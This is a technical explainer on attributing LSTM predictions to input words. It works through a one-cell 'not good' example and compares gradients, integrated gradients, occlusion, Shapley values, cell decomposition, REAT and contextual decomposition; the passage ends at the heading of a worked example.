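# Contextual decomposition and relevance propagation for explaining LSTM predictions

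## LSTM gates and the idea of a word's contribution

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the design. It became a standard component of systems for translation, speech recognition and text classification in the 2010s, but transformer networks later took over most of that work. Contextual decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation, developed for LSTMs mostly between 2017 and 2020, are methods for explaining a single prediction. Both produce an attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction.

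Suppose an LSTM trained on film reviews processes the words "not good" and its output is negative. It is hard to say what each word contributed to that output. "Good" alone would have made it positive, but it is unclear how much of that positive effect remains after "not". Simple sentiment systems avoid this problem by giving each word a fixed number of points and adding them up. But as Stanford NLP's *Deeply Moving* points out, a film described as "neither that funny, nor super witty" then gets points for "funny" and "witty" even though the sentence is negative. That page accompanies the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), 11,855 sentences from film reviews that Richard Socher and colleagues released in 2013. The SST has sentiment labels for whole sentences and for every phrase in their parse trees, 215,154 phrases in all. Researchers use it with either five classes, from very negative to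 very positive, or two.

In a points system, a word's contribution is just its points. An LSTM has no such list, and the reason lies in its equations.

### What the gates do

Each word enters the network as an embedding, a vector of numbers $x_t$, where $t$ is the word's position. In the notation of Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, the paper that introduced contextual decomposition, the network then computes

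$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
It uses these values to update its memory,

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t,$$

and then calculates its output from the new memory:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Both the memory and the output start at zero ($h_0 = c_0 = 0$). The matrices $W$ hold the weights on the current word, the matrices $V$ the weights on the previous output $h_{t-1}$, and the vectors $b$ are constants called biases. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. All of these quantities are vectors. In the SST model of Murdoch and colleagues, a word has 300 components and the memory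 has 168.

An LSTM's memory is its cell state $c_t$. At each step, the network computes a candidate update $g_t$. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of $g_t$ enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the output $h_t$. Each gate is a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal, which is either the candidate update or the stored cell state.

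Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added the input gate to protect stored contents from irrelevant later inputs, and the output gate to protect the rest of the network from currently irrelevant memory contents. Their cell had no forget gate and kept its old state in full. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) introduced the forget gate in *Learning to Forget*, where they found that the original design failed on tasks with continual input.

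After the LSTM processes the last word, a linear layer turns $h_T$ into a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The methods below mostly explain a class's score, written $S(x)$ here because $f$ already stands for the forget gate.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, emphasize that gates were designed to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. This is a fair description of the design, but it does not settle which words should get credit, because a gate's value also depends on the words. In "not good", for example, the main effect of "not" may be to close a gate.

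### A one-cell network for "not good"

A network with a single memory cell is enough to make the difficulty concrete. Let the forget and output gates stay at 1, drop the final tanh, and take the last cell state as the score. What remains is

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t g_t, \qquad i_t = \sigma(6c_{t-1}).$$

This is Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's memory update, with an input gate that depends only on the memory. Each word's input is 1 multiplied by the word's own weight, which is −1 for "not" and 1.5 for "good", so the candidates are $\tanh(-1) = -0.762$ and $\tanh(1.5) = 0.905$. The gate's recurrent weight of 6 makes it open wide when the memory is positive and nearly shut when the memory is negative, which is a rough but usable model of negation.

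At the first step the memory is empty, so the gate is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the cell state becomes $0.5 \times (-0.762) = -0.381$. At the second step the gate is $\sigma(6 \times -0.381) = 0.092$, so "good" adds only $0.092 \times 0.905 = 0.084$ to the memory, and the score is $-0.381 + 0.084 = -0.297$.

If "not" is replaced by a zero, the memory is still empty when "good" arrives, the gate is at 0.5, and the score is +0.453. With "not" alone the score is −0.381, and with both words replaced by zeros it is 0. "Not" therefore has two effects in this network. It puts −0.381 into the memory, and it cuts what "good" adds from 0.453 to 0.084. The first effect plainly belongs to "not", but the second is harder to assign to one word.

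### Why a gated product has no unique split

If a score were a sum $a + b$, a change in $a$ and a change in $b$ would each have a definite effect, and the two effects would account for everything. With a product they don't. Let a gate move from a reference value $i_0$ to $i$ while its signal moves from $g_0$ to $g$. Then

$$ig - i_0g_0 = i_0(g-g_0) + (i-i_0)g_0 + (i-i_0)(g-g_0).$$

The first term comes from the change in the signal alone, and the second from the change in the gate alone. The third is zero unless both differ from their reference values, and the algebra doesn't assign it to either one. At the second step of the example, the references are the gate's value without "not" ($i_0 = 0.5$) and a zero signal ($g_0 = 0$), and the three terms are 0.453, 0 and −0.369.

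Other reference values are just as defensible, and they change the answer. If the reference is a closed gate, $i_0 = 0$, with $g_0 = 0$ as before, both single terms vanish and the whole 0.084 is joint. If the gate's reference is instead its observed value, 0.092, the whole 0.084 belongs to the signal. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, using the function $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). One method, integrated gradients, divides the result equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the comparison input is (0, 0), but gives all of it to $x_2$ when the comparison input is (1, 0). The function and the prediction are the same in both cases, but changing the comparison input changes the question being answered. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such choices.

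One response is to stop forcing everything onto single words. A phrase score is one attribution for a group of words taken together, and it need not equal the sum of the words' own scores. The difference, the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts, is the interaction. If a score here means the network's output with only those words present, the interaction in "not good" is

$$-0.297 - (-0.381 + 0.453) = -0.369,$$

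which is the joint term from the product again. That is no accident, since the product $i_2g_2$ is the only place in this network where the two words meet. Murdoch and colleagues built contextual decomposition on the same observation about full-sized LSTMs, treating the gating products as the place where interactions between words arise. (The match is less clean there. Words also meet inside each sigmoid and tanh, because a curved function of a sum doesn't split into one piece per summand either.)

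### Five general-purpose scores

Several attribution methods apply to almost any network, and they were the obvious competitors when researchers turned to LSTMs.

The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}S$ is the simplest. It measures how fast the score would change if the embedding of word $t$ changed slightly. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, reduce it to one number per word by taking its squared length,

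$$R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} S(x) \rVert^2.$$

This requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. The resulting score is never negative, so it cannot distinguish words that support a class from words that count against it.

Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the input's value,

$$R_t = x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} S(x),$$

for the same cost, and the result has a sign. If the score were a linear function of the input with no constant term, this would be exact. Curved functions break it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced. Sigmoid and tanh flatten out at both ends, and an LSTM applies them at every step.

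Their remedy is integrated gradients. Choose a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (for text they suggest all-zero embeddings), move in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and accumulate the gradient along the way:

$$R_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to $S(x) - S(x')$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point requires a gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their method is the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied four sets of conditions that single it out within a class of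 methods. The baseline is still hard to choose. Murdoch and colleagues had to experiment at length and correspond with the method's inventors before the method gave reasonable values on their LSTMs. They settled on a string of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores within each review, but about 6% of their Yelp restaurant and business reviews still gave unusable output.

Occlusion avoids derivatives altogether. It replaces one word by zeros and records the change,

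$$R_t = S(x) - S(x_{|x_t=0}).$$

A sentence of $T$ words needs $T$ extra forward passes of $T$ steps each, so the work grows with the square of the length. Some papers use the change in the class's probability or log-probability instead of its score. The method is easy to understand and hard to dismiss because it measures how the network actually behaves. But a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, so the change in score may reflect the oddity of the input more than the importance of the word.

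The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Write $v(A)$ for the score when only the words in the set $A$ are present, and $N$ for the set of all $T$ words. Word $t$ receives

$$\phi_t = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|A|!\,(T-|A|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{t\}) - v(A)\big].$$

The formula gives the average change in the score when word $t$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty input. Each word keeps its place in the sentence regardless of when it is added. For a given $v$ with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, this is the only rule that distributes exactly $v(N)$, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player that never changes the value of $v$, and is linear in $v$.

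Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires the score for all $2^T$ subsets of the words. That is about a million subsets for 20 words and about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ for the longest SST reviews, which have 52. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews the many ways of approximating these values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains how different ways of switching a feature off define different games, so the same prediction can have different Shapley values.

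### Which scores add up

Here are the four signed methods on the one-cell network, with zeros as the baseline. The score they are meant to explain is −0.297.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum | Cost for $T$ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.306 | +0.025 | −0.281 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | −0.556 | +0.259 | −0.297 | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
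| Occlusion | −0.750 | +0.084 | −0.666 | $T+1$ forward passes |
| Shapley value | −0.565 | +0.268 | −0.297 | $2^T$ forward passes |

Only the integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the score. The occlusion total is off by −0.369, which is exactly the interaction, because removing either "not" or "good" removes the interaction, so occlusion counts it twice. The Shapley value assigns half of the interaction to each word, which lowers the value for "good" from 0.453 to 0.268.

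Gradient × input comes close only by luck. Its score for "good" is too small because tanh is already fairly flat at 1.5. Raising the weight of "good" to 3 makes it a stronger word and increases the amount it adds to the memory, but its score falls from 0.025 to 0.003.

All four methods give "not" a negative score and "good" a positive one, but their scores for "good" differ by a factor of ten. The occlusion score of +0.084 is what "good" added given that "not" was present. The Shapley value averages that with what "good" would have added by itself. Someone who wants to know what happened in this forward pass may reasonably prefer the occlusion score for "good", even though the occlusion scores for the two words do not sum to the total.

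The technical name for adding up, in the literature on layer-wise relevance propagation, is conservation. That method starts with the output score and passes it backward through the network in shares called relevance. If $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the share that neuron $k$ passes to neuron $j$ in the layer below, the rules are

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k},$$

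so the total in every layer equals the score, apart from any relevance that stays with the biases. For integrated gradients the total is $S(x) - S(x')$, which equals the score only if the baseline scores zero. It does here, but an LSTM with biases generally gives some non-zero score even to an all-zero input.

Conservation is worth having and proves rather little. Scores of +10 for "not" and −10.297 for "good" would satisfy it perfectly.

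An explanation should above all be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, which is dangerous if, as in their example, a judge relies on it when a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. They found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests resting on unstated assumptions. One of these assumptions is that different parts of the input contribute independently. The phrase "not good" violates it, with an interaction of −0.369 in the one-cell network. Describing the network's behaviour on this phrase takes three numbers (−0.381, +0.453 and the interaction), so a list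 of two word scores must leave something out. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendation to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation that simplifies the model will always be inaccurate somewhere.

Arras and colleagues note that when an attribution looks strange, the explanation may be bad, or it may be fine and the classifier wrong. If a network scored "not good" as positive, a faithful attribution would look wrong to a human reader. SST's phrase labels can't resolve this by themselves, because they record how people judged each phrase, so agreement with them is mainly evidence of plausibility.

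## Splitting the cell state into one term per word

The one-cell network's score for "not good" is a running total: "not" adds −0.381 and "good" adds 0.084. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used this kind of sum as the basis of an attribution method for full-sized LSTMs, about a year before contextual decomposition. The method needs a single forward pass because it uses only the gate values and cell states computed during that pass.

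### One factor per word

A class's score is $S = w \cdot h_T$, where $w$ holds the final layer's weights for that class. Since $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$ and the memory starts at zero, $\tanh(c_T)$ equals the sum of its own changes from word to word:

$$\tanh(c_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1})\big].$$

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Every intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last one survives. Multiplying by the output gate and the class weights gives each word a score,

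$$d_t = w \cdot \big(o_T \odot [\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1})]\big), \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t.$$

Softmax exponentiates $S$, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so $e^S = e^{d_1} \times e^{d_2} \times \dots \times e^{d_T}$, with one factor per word. A factor above 1 raises the class's probability relative to the others, and a factor below 1 lowers it. In the one-cell network, the factors are 0.683 for "not" and 1.087 for "good", and their product is 0.743, which is $e^{-0.297}$.

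Murdoch and Szlam call this version the cell difference. The term $d_t$ is the score after word $t$ minus the score after word $t-1$, except that it uses the final output gate for both scores.

### Multiplying by the later forget gates

The cell difference goes wrong when the network forgets. Rearranging the memory update gives

$$c_t - c_{t-1} = i_t \odot g_t - (1 - f_t) \odot c_{t-1}.$$

In the cell difference, only $i_t \odot g_t$ is new content from word $t$. The rest is older content that the network discards at that step, and the cell difference attributes this removal to word $t$.

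Suppose a full stop follows "not good" in the one-cell network, adding nothing to the memory but setting the forget gate to 0.2. The final score is $0.2 \times (-0.297) = -0.059$. The cell differences are −0.381 for "not", +0.084 for "good" and +0.238 for the full stop, so the full stop looks like the most positive word in the review.

The alternative is to follow each word's update to the end of the sentence. Substituting the memory update into itself gives, for three words,

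$$c_3 = f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot g_1 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot g_2 + i_3 \odot g_3,$$

and in general

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad e_t = F_t \odot i_t \odot g_t, \qquad F_t = \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k.$$

Here $F_t$ is the fraction of the memory after word $t$ that survives all the later forget gates, with $F_T = 1$. The final memory is now an exact sum with one term per word. The score still depends on $\tanh(c_T)$, so Murdoch and Szlam telescope again, this time over the partial sums $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, which equal $F_t \odot c_t$:

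$$a_t = w \cdot \big(o_T \odot [\tanh(F_t \odot c_t) - \tanh(F_{t-1} \odot c_{t-1})]\big).$$

These scores also add up to $S$. They are the cell decomposition, and on the three-word example they come to −0.076, +0.017 and 0.

Murdoch and Szlam preferred this version because the cell difference gave them many false positives. In their example, an LSTM that answers questions about films is asked who starred in *West Is West*. The cell decomposition picks out "it stars" and the actor's name, Aqib Khan, and gives most of the other words a factor of 1. The cell differences for the same text vary widely from word to word and are hard to interpret.

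The drawback of this correction is that a word's score never includes the effect the word has by changing a gate. Without the full stop, the score would return to −0.297, so the full stop did change the output by 0.238. The cell decomposition attributes none of this change to the full stop and instead shrinks the scores of the other two words.

The order of the telescoping also matters, because tanh flattens out. If two words each contribute 1 to the same memory cell, the earlier one gets $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ and the later one gets $\tanh(2) - \tanh(1) = 0.202$. Reading order is a natural choice for text, but contextual decomposition has to split sums whose terms have no natural order. For those sums, Murdoch and colleagues average over all orderings.

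Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, derived the same expansion of the cell state into a sum over words while studying which parts of an LSTM matter for its performance. They replaced the candidate update with a linear function of the current word alone, so that context could enter only through the gates. On English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 38.19 to 37.84. Removing the gates, and with them the memory cell, lowered it to 26.52. Results on language modelling, parsing and question answering were similar. The gated sum therefore seems to account for most of an LSTM's performance, which is encouraging for a method that splits it up. But the same result means that much of the network's information about context is in the weights of the sum, which depend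 on other words.

### Turning word scores into rules

Murdoch and Szlam wanted more than coloured words, so they used the scores to search for phrases that consistently favour one class. For a task with two classes, they take every place where a phrase occurs, multiply the factors of its words, and compare the averages:

$$Q = \frac{\text{average of } \prod_t e^{a_t^{(1)}}}{\text{average of } \prod_t e^{a_t^{(2)}}}.$$

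The products run over the words of the phrase, and the superscript denotes the class. A phrase with $Q$ well above 1 signals class 1, while one with $Q$ below 1 favours class 2 with strength $1/Q$.

There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so the search scores and ranks only runs of consecutive words whose factors exceed 1.1 for some class. In the one-cell network, "good" would pass this threshold by itself, with a factor of 1.57, but its factor after "not" is 1.09, just below the threshold.

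The ranked list then serves as a classifier. It checks a new document for each phrase in turn, starting with the strongest, and returns the class of the first one found.

Murdoch and Szlam tried this on the two-class SST and on Yelp reviews, with 560,000 reviews for training and 38,000 for testing. Yelp reviews average 160 words, much longer than SST sentences. The third dataset, WikiMovies, has more than 100,000 questions about films, each paired with Wikipedia articles that contain the answer. One LSTM turns the question into a vector, and a second LSTM processes the article with that vector attached to every word. At each name or other entity in the article, the network estimates the probability that it is the answer. Patterns for WikiMovies have to end at the candidate answer and may contain a placeholder that matches any entity.

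The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data. The gradient rules come from the same search, but with gradient sizes as the word scores.

| Classifier | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from cell difference | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

On WikiMovies the best rules come within six points of the LSTM and within two points of the best earlier system, a memory network that scored 76.2%, which is surprisingly good for string matching. Murdoch and Szlam write that the cell decomposition equals or outperforms the cell difference, but on SST it is 1.2 points behind. That is about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences, which is weak evidence either way. The cell decomposition's advantage on Yelp is much clearer and fits the explanation from forgetting,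 since a longer review gives the forget gates more steps at which to discard information.

On WikiMovies, the advantage of the cell decomposition depends on the type of question. When the question asks for a film's genre, its rules are right 65% of the time, compared with 42% for the cell difference and 21% for gradients. When the question asks which film an actor appeared in, all three methods score 77% or 78%.

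The phrases look sensible. They include "definitely come back again" and "not worth the money" for Yelp, "riveting documentary" and "never catches fire" for SST, and "written by" followed by an entity for questions about a film's writer. The rules misclassify one review because "gets the job done" counts as positive, though the review goes on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". They misclassify another because "mess" counts as negative, though the review calls the film a gorgeous, mind-blowing mess. The LSTM classified both reviews correctly.

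The table is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because Murdoch and Szlam compared the rules with the true labels, not with the LSTM's outputs. With two classes, the reported accuracies mean that the rules could agree with the LSTM on anywhere from 81.8% to 91.2% of reviews on Yelp, and from 63.5% to 88.9% of examples on SST. A phrase can also predict the label well without having caused the network's decision. Better evidence for the scores comes from comparing the table's rows on Yelp and WikiMovies, where the word scores changed but the search procedure was nearly the same.

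### REAT, a version for other recurrent networks

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, extended the idea beyond LSTMs in a method called REAT. They start from a general update rule for the output vector,

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde{h}_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old vector that the network keeps and $\tilde{h}_t$ is whatever word $t$ adds. A word's score is what it adds, multiplied by all later values of $\alpha$ and by the class weights:

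$$r_t = w \cdot (A_t \odot \tilde{h}_t) = w \cdot (A_t \odot h_t - A_{t-1} \odot h_{t-1}), \qquad A_t = \alpha_{t+1} \odot \dots \odot \alpha_T.$$

The rule is exact for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM that has no separate cell state. There $\alpha_t$ is the GRU's update gate. An LSTM follows the rule only approximately. Du and colleagues ignore the tanh between the cell state and the output, which leads to $\alpha_t = f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. Putting this into the formula cancels all the output gates except the last:

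$$r_t = w \cdot \big(o_T \odot [F_t \odot \tanh(c_t) - F_{t-1} \odot \tanh(c_{t-1})]\big).$$

On an LSTM, REAT differs from Murdoch and Szlam's cell decomposition only in applying the forget gates after the tanh instead of before it. This makes little difference for small cell states. But if a cell holds 2 and the forget gates keep half of it, REAT gives $0.5 \times \tanh(2) = 0.482$ and the cell decomposition gives $\tanh(1) = 0.762$. The cell decomposition follows the LSTM's own order, which applies the forget gates first and the final tanh afterwards. Both sets of scores still add up to $S$.

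Du and colleagues tested REAT on 142 SST texts with two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher attribution and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On their LSTM, the average drop was 0.318 for REAT, 0.253 for integrated gradients, 0.199 for gradient × input and 0.207 for a plain difference of output vectors without forgetting. On a GRU, the drop for REAT was only slightly larger than for gradient × input (0.311 versus 0.301). They did not include the cell decomposition or contextual decomposition in the comparison, although they name both as the closest earlier work.

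In one case study, they checked REAT's attribution more directly by replacing a word. Their LSTM was 99.97% confident that a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and REAT attributed more of this prediction to "terribly" than to any other word. When they replaced "terribly" with "extremely", the prediction became positive with 81% confidence, and with "very" the confidence was more than 99%.

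Du and colleagues also present REAT as a method for phrases and give a separate formula for the score of words $q$ to $r$. This formula equals the sum of the word scores $r_q, \dots, r_r$, because the intermediate terms cancel when the scores are added. Du and colleagues partly attribute the weaker results of the other methods to having to sum word scores, but REAT's phrase score is also such a sum.

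### What the sum leaves out

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had already tested the cell decomposition independently in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, along with a GRU version identical to REAT's. One test used networks that predict whether the next verb will be singular or plural. When the LSTM was right, the highest-scoring word was the verb's subject 86% of the time, compared with 27% for a word picked at random. Results were similar for three other kinds of gated network, at 84% to 90%. But on newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words, the highest-scoring word was a marked one 72% of the time for an LSTM and only 36% to 54% of the time for the other three.

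Poerner and colleagues advised against the method despite its good results on LSTMs. Information in a gated network passes additively through the memory and multiplicatively through the effect of earlier outputs on later gates and candidates. The decomposition tracks only the additive route. In a standard LSTM, the term $e_t$ is therefore attributed to word $t$ even though it depends on every word in the sentence, on earlier words through $h_{t-1}$ and on later ones through the forget gates.

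For "not good", with no forgetting and no final tanh, the cell difference, the cell decomposition and REAT all give −0.381 for "not" and +0.084 for "good". These are the changes in the score when the words arrive one at a time in reading order, one of the two orderings that the Shapley value averages. "Not" gets the same score it would get alone, and its effect on the gate appears only as a smaller score for "good".

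The two scores alone don't show that any negation took place. A network with its gate fixed at 0.5 would produce the same scores for "not" followed by a faintly positive word with a candidate value of 0.167. In a larger LSTM, the negation could be missing from the scores entirely. If the network stored "not" in a memory cell that has no weight in the final layer and only closes the gate on "good", then "not" would score zero and "good" close to zero.

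Scoring the phrase as a whole does not capture the interaction between its words. The phrase score of −0.297 is the correct total, but because it is always the sum of the word scores, the interaction is zero by construction, not the −0.369 measured from the network's outputs. Murdoch (2019), in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, a thesis that covers both this method and contextual decomposition, also criticizes word-level scores, including the cell decomposition, for ignoring the interactions that make LSTMs accurate. Giving "not" credit for the closed gate requires splitting the gate's own value among the words that set it.

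## How contextual decomposition follows a phrase through the gates

In "not good", the first word lowers the input gate for the second from 0.5 to 0.092. Contextual decomposition (CD), the method of Murdoch and colleagues, tracks such changes during the forward pass. The user picks a phrase, from a single word to the whole sentence, and CD splits every LSTM state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that comes from everything else. It does not divide the score among all the words.

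### Two parts of every state

Let the phrase run from word $q$ to word $r$. At every step $t$, CD writes the output vector and the cell state as

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c.$$

The $\beta$ parts are due solely to the phrase. The $\gamma$ parts contain the rest, including anything that the phrase and its surroundings produced jointly. All four start at zero. After the last word, the class score splits in the same way,

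$$S = w \cdot h_T = w \cdot \beta_T + w \cdot \gamma_T,$$

and $w \cdot \beta_T$ is the phrase score. (If the final layer has a bias, it belongs to neither part.) Murdoch and colleagues interpret the phrase score like a coefficient in logistic regression, because it enters the softmax in the same way.

The vector $\beta_T$ doesn't depend on the class, so a single run gives the phrase's score for every class, while gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each class. The difference matters little with two sentiment classes, but it matters for a network that predicts the next word, where every word in the vocabulary is a class.

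The rest of the algorithm computes the parts at step $t$ from the parts at step $t-1$. It has to handle the nonlinear functions inside the gates and the products of gates and signals.

### Splitting a sigmoid or a tanh

CD first sorts the sum inside each gate, and inside the candidate update, into phrase, context and bias. For $k = i$, $f$ or $g$, let $u_k$ be the phrase's part of the sum and $v_k$ the context's part. If word $t$ is inside the phrase,

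$$u_k = V_k\beta_{t-1} + W_k x_t, \qquad v_k = V_k\gamma_{t-1}.$$

If it is outside,

$$u_k = V_k\beta_{t-1}, \qquad v_k = V_k\gamma_{t-1} + W_k x_t.$$

The next task is to write $\sigma(u_k + v_k + b_k)$ as a sum of three contributions. Murdoch and Szlam's telescoping sum would do this for any fixed order of the terms, but the result depends on the order. There is no reason to put $u_k$ before $v_k$ or after it, so Murdoch and colleagues average over the orderings. Two terms of 1 inside a tanh then get 0.482 each. For $N$ terms $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the contribution of $y_j$ is

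$$L_{\tanh}(y_j) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\tanh\big(s_{\pi,j} + y_j\big) - \tanh\big(s_{\pi,j}\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orderings and $s_{\pi,j}$ is the sum of the terms that come before $y_j$ in the ordering $\pi$. This is the Shapley value again, but the players are now the terms inside one activation function, not the words of the sentence. With at most four terms there are at most 24 orderings, so the calculation is cheap.

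The bias is an exception to the averaging. Murdoch and colleagues report that CD worked better when they allowed only orderings that start with the bias. With three terms, that leaves two orderings, and the gate's three shares are

$$B_k = \sigma(b_k),$$
$$P_k = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(u_k + b_k) - \sigma(b_k)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(u_k + v_k + b_k) - \sigma(v_k + b_k)\big],$$
$$C_k = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(v_k + b_k) - \sigma(b_k)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(u_k + v_k + b_k) - \sigma(u_k + b_k)\big].$$

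Here $B$ stands for bias, $P$ for phrase and $C$ for context. The three shares always add up to the gate's actual value. The candidate update has the same formulas with tanh in place of $\sigma$.

These formulas follow the code in *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a software repository from the INK Lab at the University of Southern California. Its file for CD has a 2018 copyright notice in Murdoch's name. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the differences in a telescoping sum add up to the tanh of the total. But $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so for a sigmoid they add up to the gate's value minus 0.5. Murdoch and colleagues write only that the sigmoid case is analogous, and don't specify which term receives the missing 0.5. The code includes it in the bias's share, which is the whole of $\sigma(b_k)$.

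This makes $B_k$ the gate's value when neither the word nor the previous output contributes anything. Even a gate with a bias of zero has a bias share of 0.5. The other two shares are changes from $B_k$, and they are negative when the phrase or the context lowers the gate's value.

The code also differs slightly from the paper. Murdoch and colleagues' equations treat the current word and the previous output as separate terms and split the gate into up to four contributions. The code adds the word to $u_k$ or $v_k$ before splitting, as above, which gives slightly different results. Suppose that the word and the phrase's earlier output each add 1 to a gate, the context adds −2, and the bias is zero. The phrase's share is then 0.408 with the paper's equations and 0.381 with the code.

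### Sorting the products

With each gate written as a sum, CD can multiply out the memory update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. The forget gate has three shares and the old memory has two parts, so their product has six terms. The input gate and the candidate have three shares each, which makes nine more. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count the same 15 products in a study that adapts CD to next-word prediction. Five of the 15 go to $\beta$ and ten to $\gamma$:

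| Share of the gate | × phrase's part of the signal | × context's part of the signal | × bias's part of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ |
| Context | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| Bias | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |

For the forget gate, the signal is the old memory, which has no separate bias part, so the last column applies only to the input gate. Written out, the recursion is

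$$\beta_t^c = (P_f + B_f) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + P_i \odot (P_g + B_g) + B_i \odot P_g,$$

$$\gamma_t^c = f_t \odot \gamma_{t-1}^c + C_f \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + C_i \odot g_t + (P_i + B_i) \odot C_g + B_i \odot B_g.$$

The same two equations hold inside and outside the phrase, because the definitions of $u_k$ and $v_k$ already account for the difference.

$\beta_t^c$ is the sum of five terms. $B_f \odot \beta_{t-1}^c$ is what the phrase has already stored, scaled by the forget gate's value from its bias alone, and $P_f \odot \beta_{t-1}^c$ corrects this for the phrase's own effect on the gate. $B_i \odot P_g$ is new content from the phrase, scaled by the input gate's value from its bias alone. $P_i \odot P_g$ is the phrase's effect on the input gate multiplied by the phrase's own content, which is how one word of a phrase can negate another. $P_i \odot B_g$ is the extra amount of the candidate's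 bias that enters because the phrase changed the input gate.

To get from the memory to the output, CD splits the tanh of two terms by averaging both orders, and multiplies each part by the complete output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot \tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta_t^c) + \tanh(\beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c) - \tanh(\gamma_t^c)\big], \qquad \gamma_t = h_t - \beta_t.$$

Before the phrase begins, $\beta$ is zero and the calculation is an ordinary forward pass. After the phrase ends, its content stays in the memory and also affects later gates and candidates through $V_k\beta_{t-1}$, an effect that the cell decomposition does not capture.

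### "Not good" in the one-cell network

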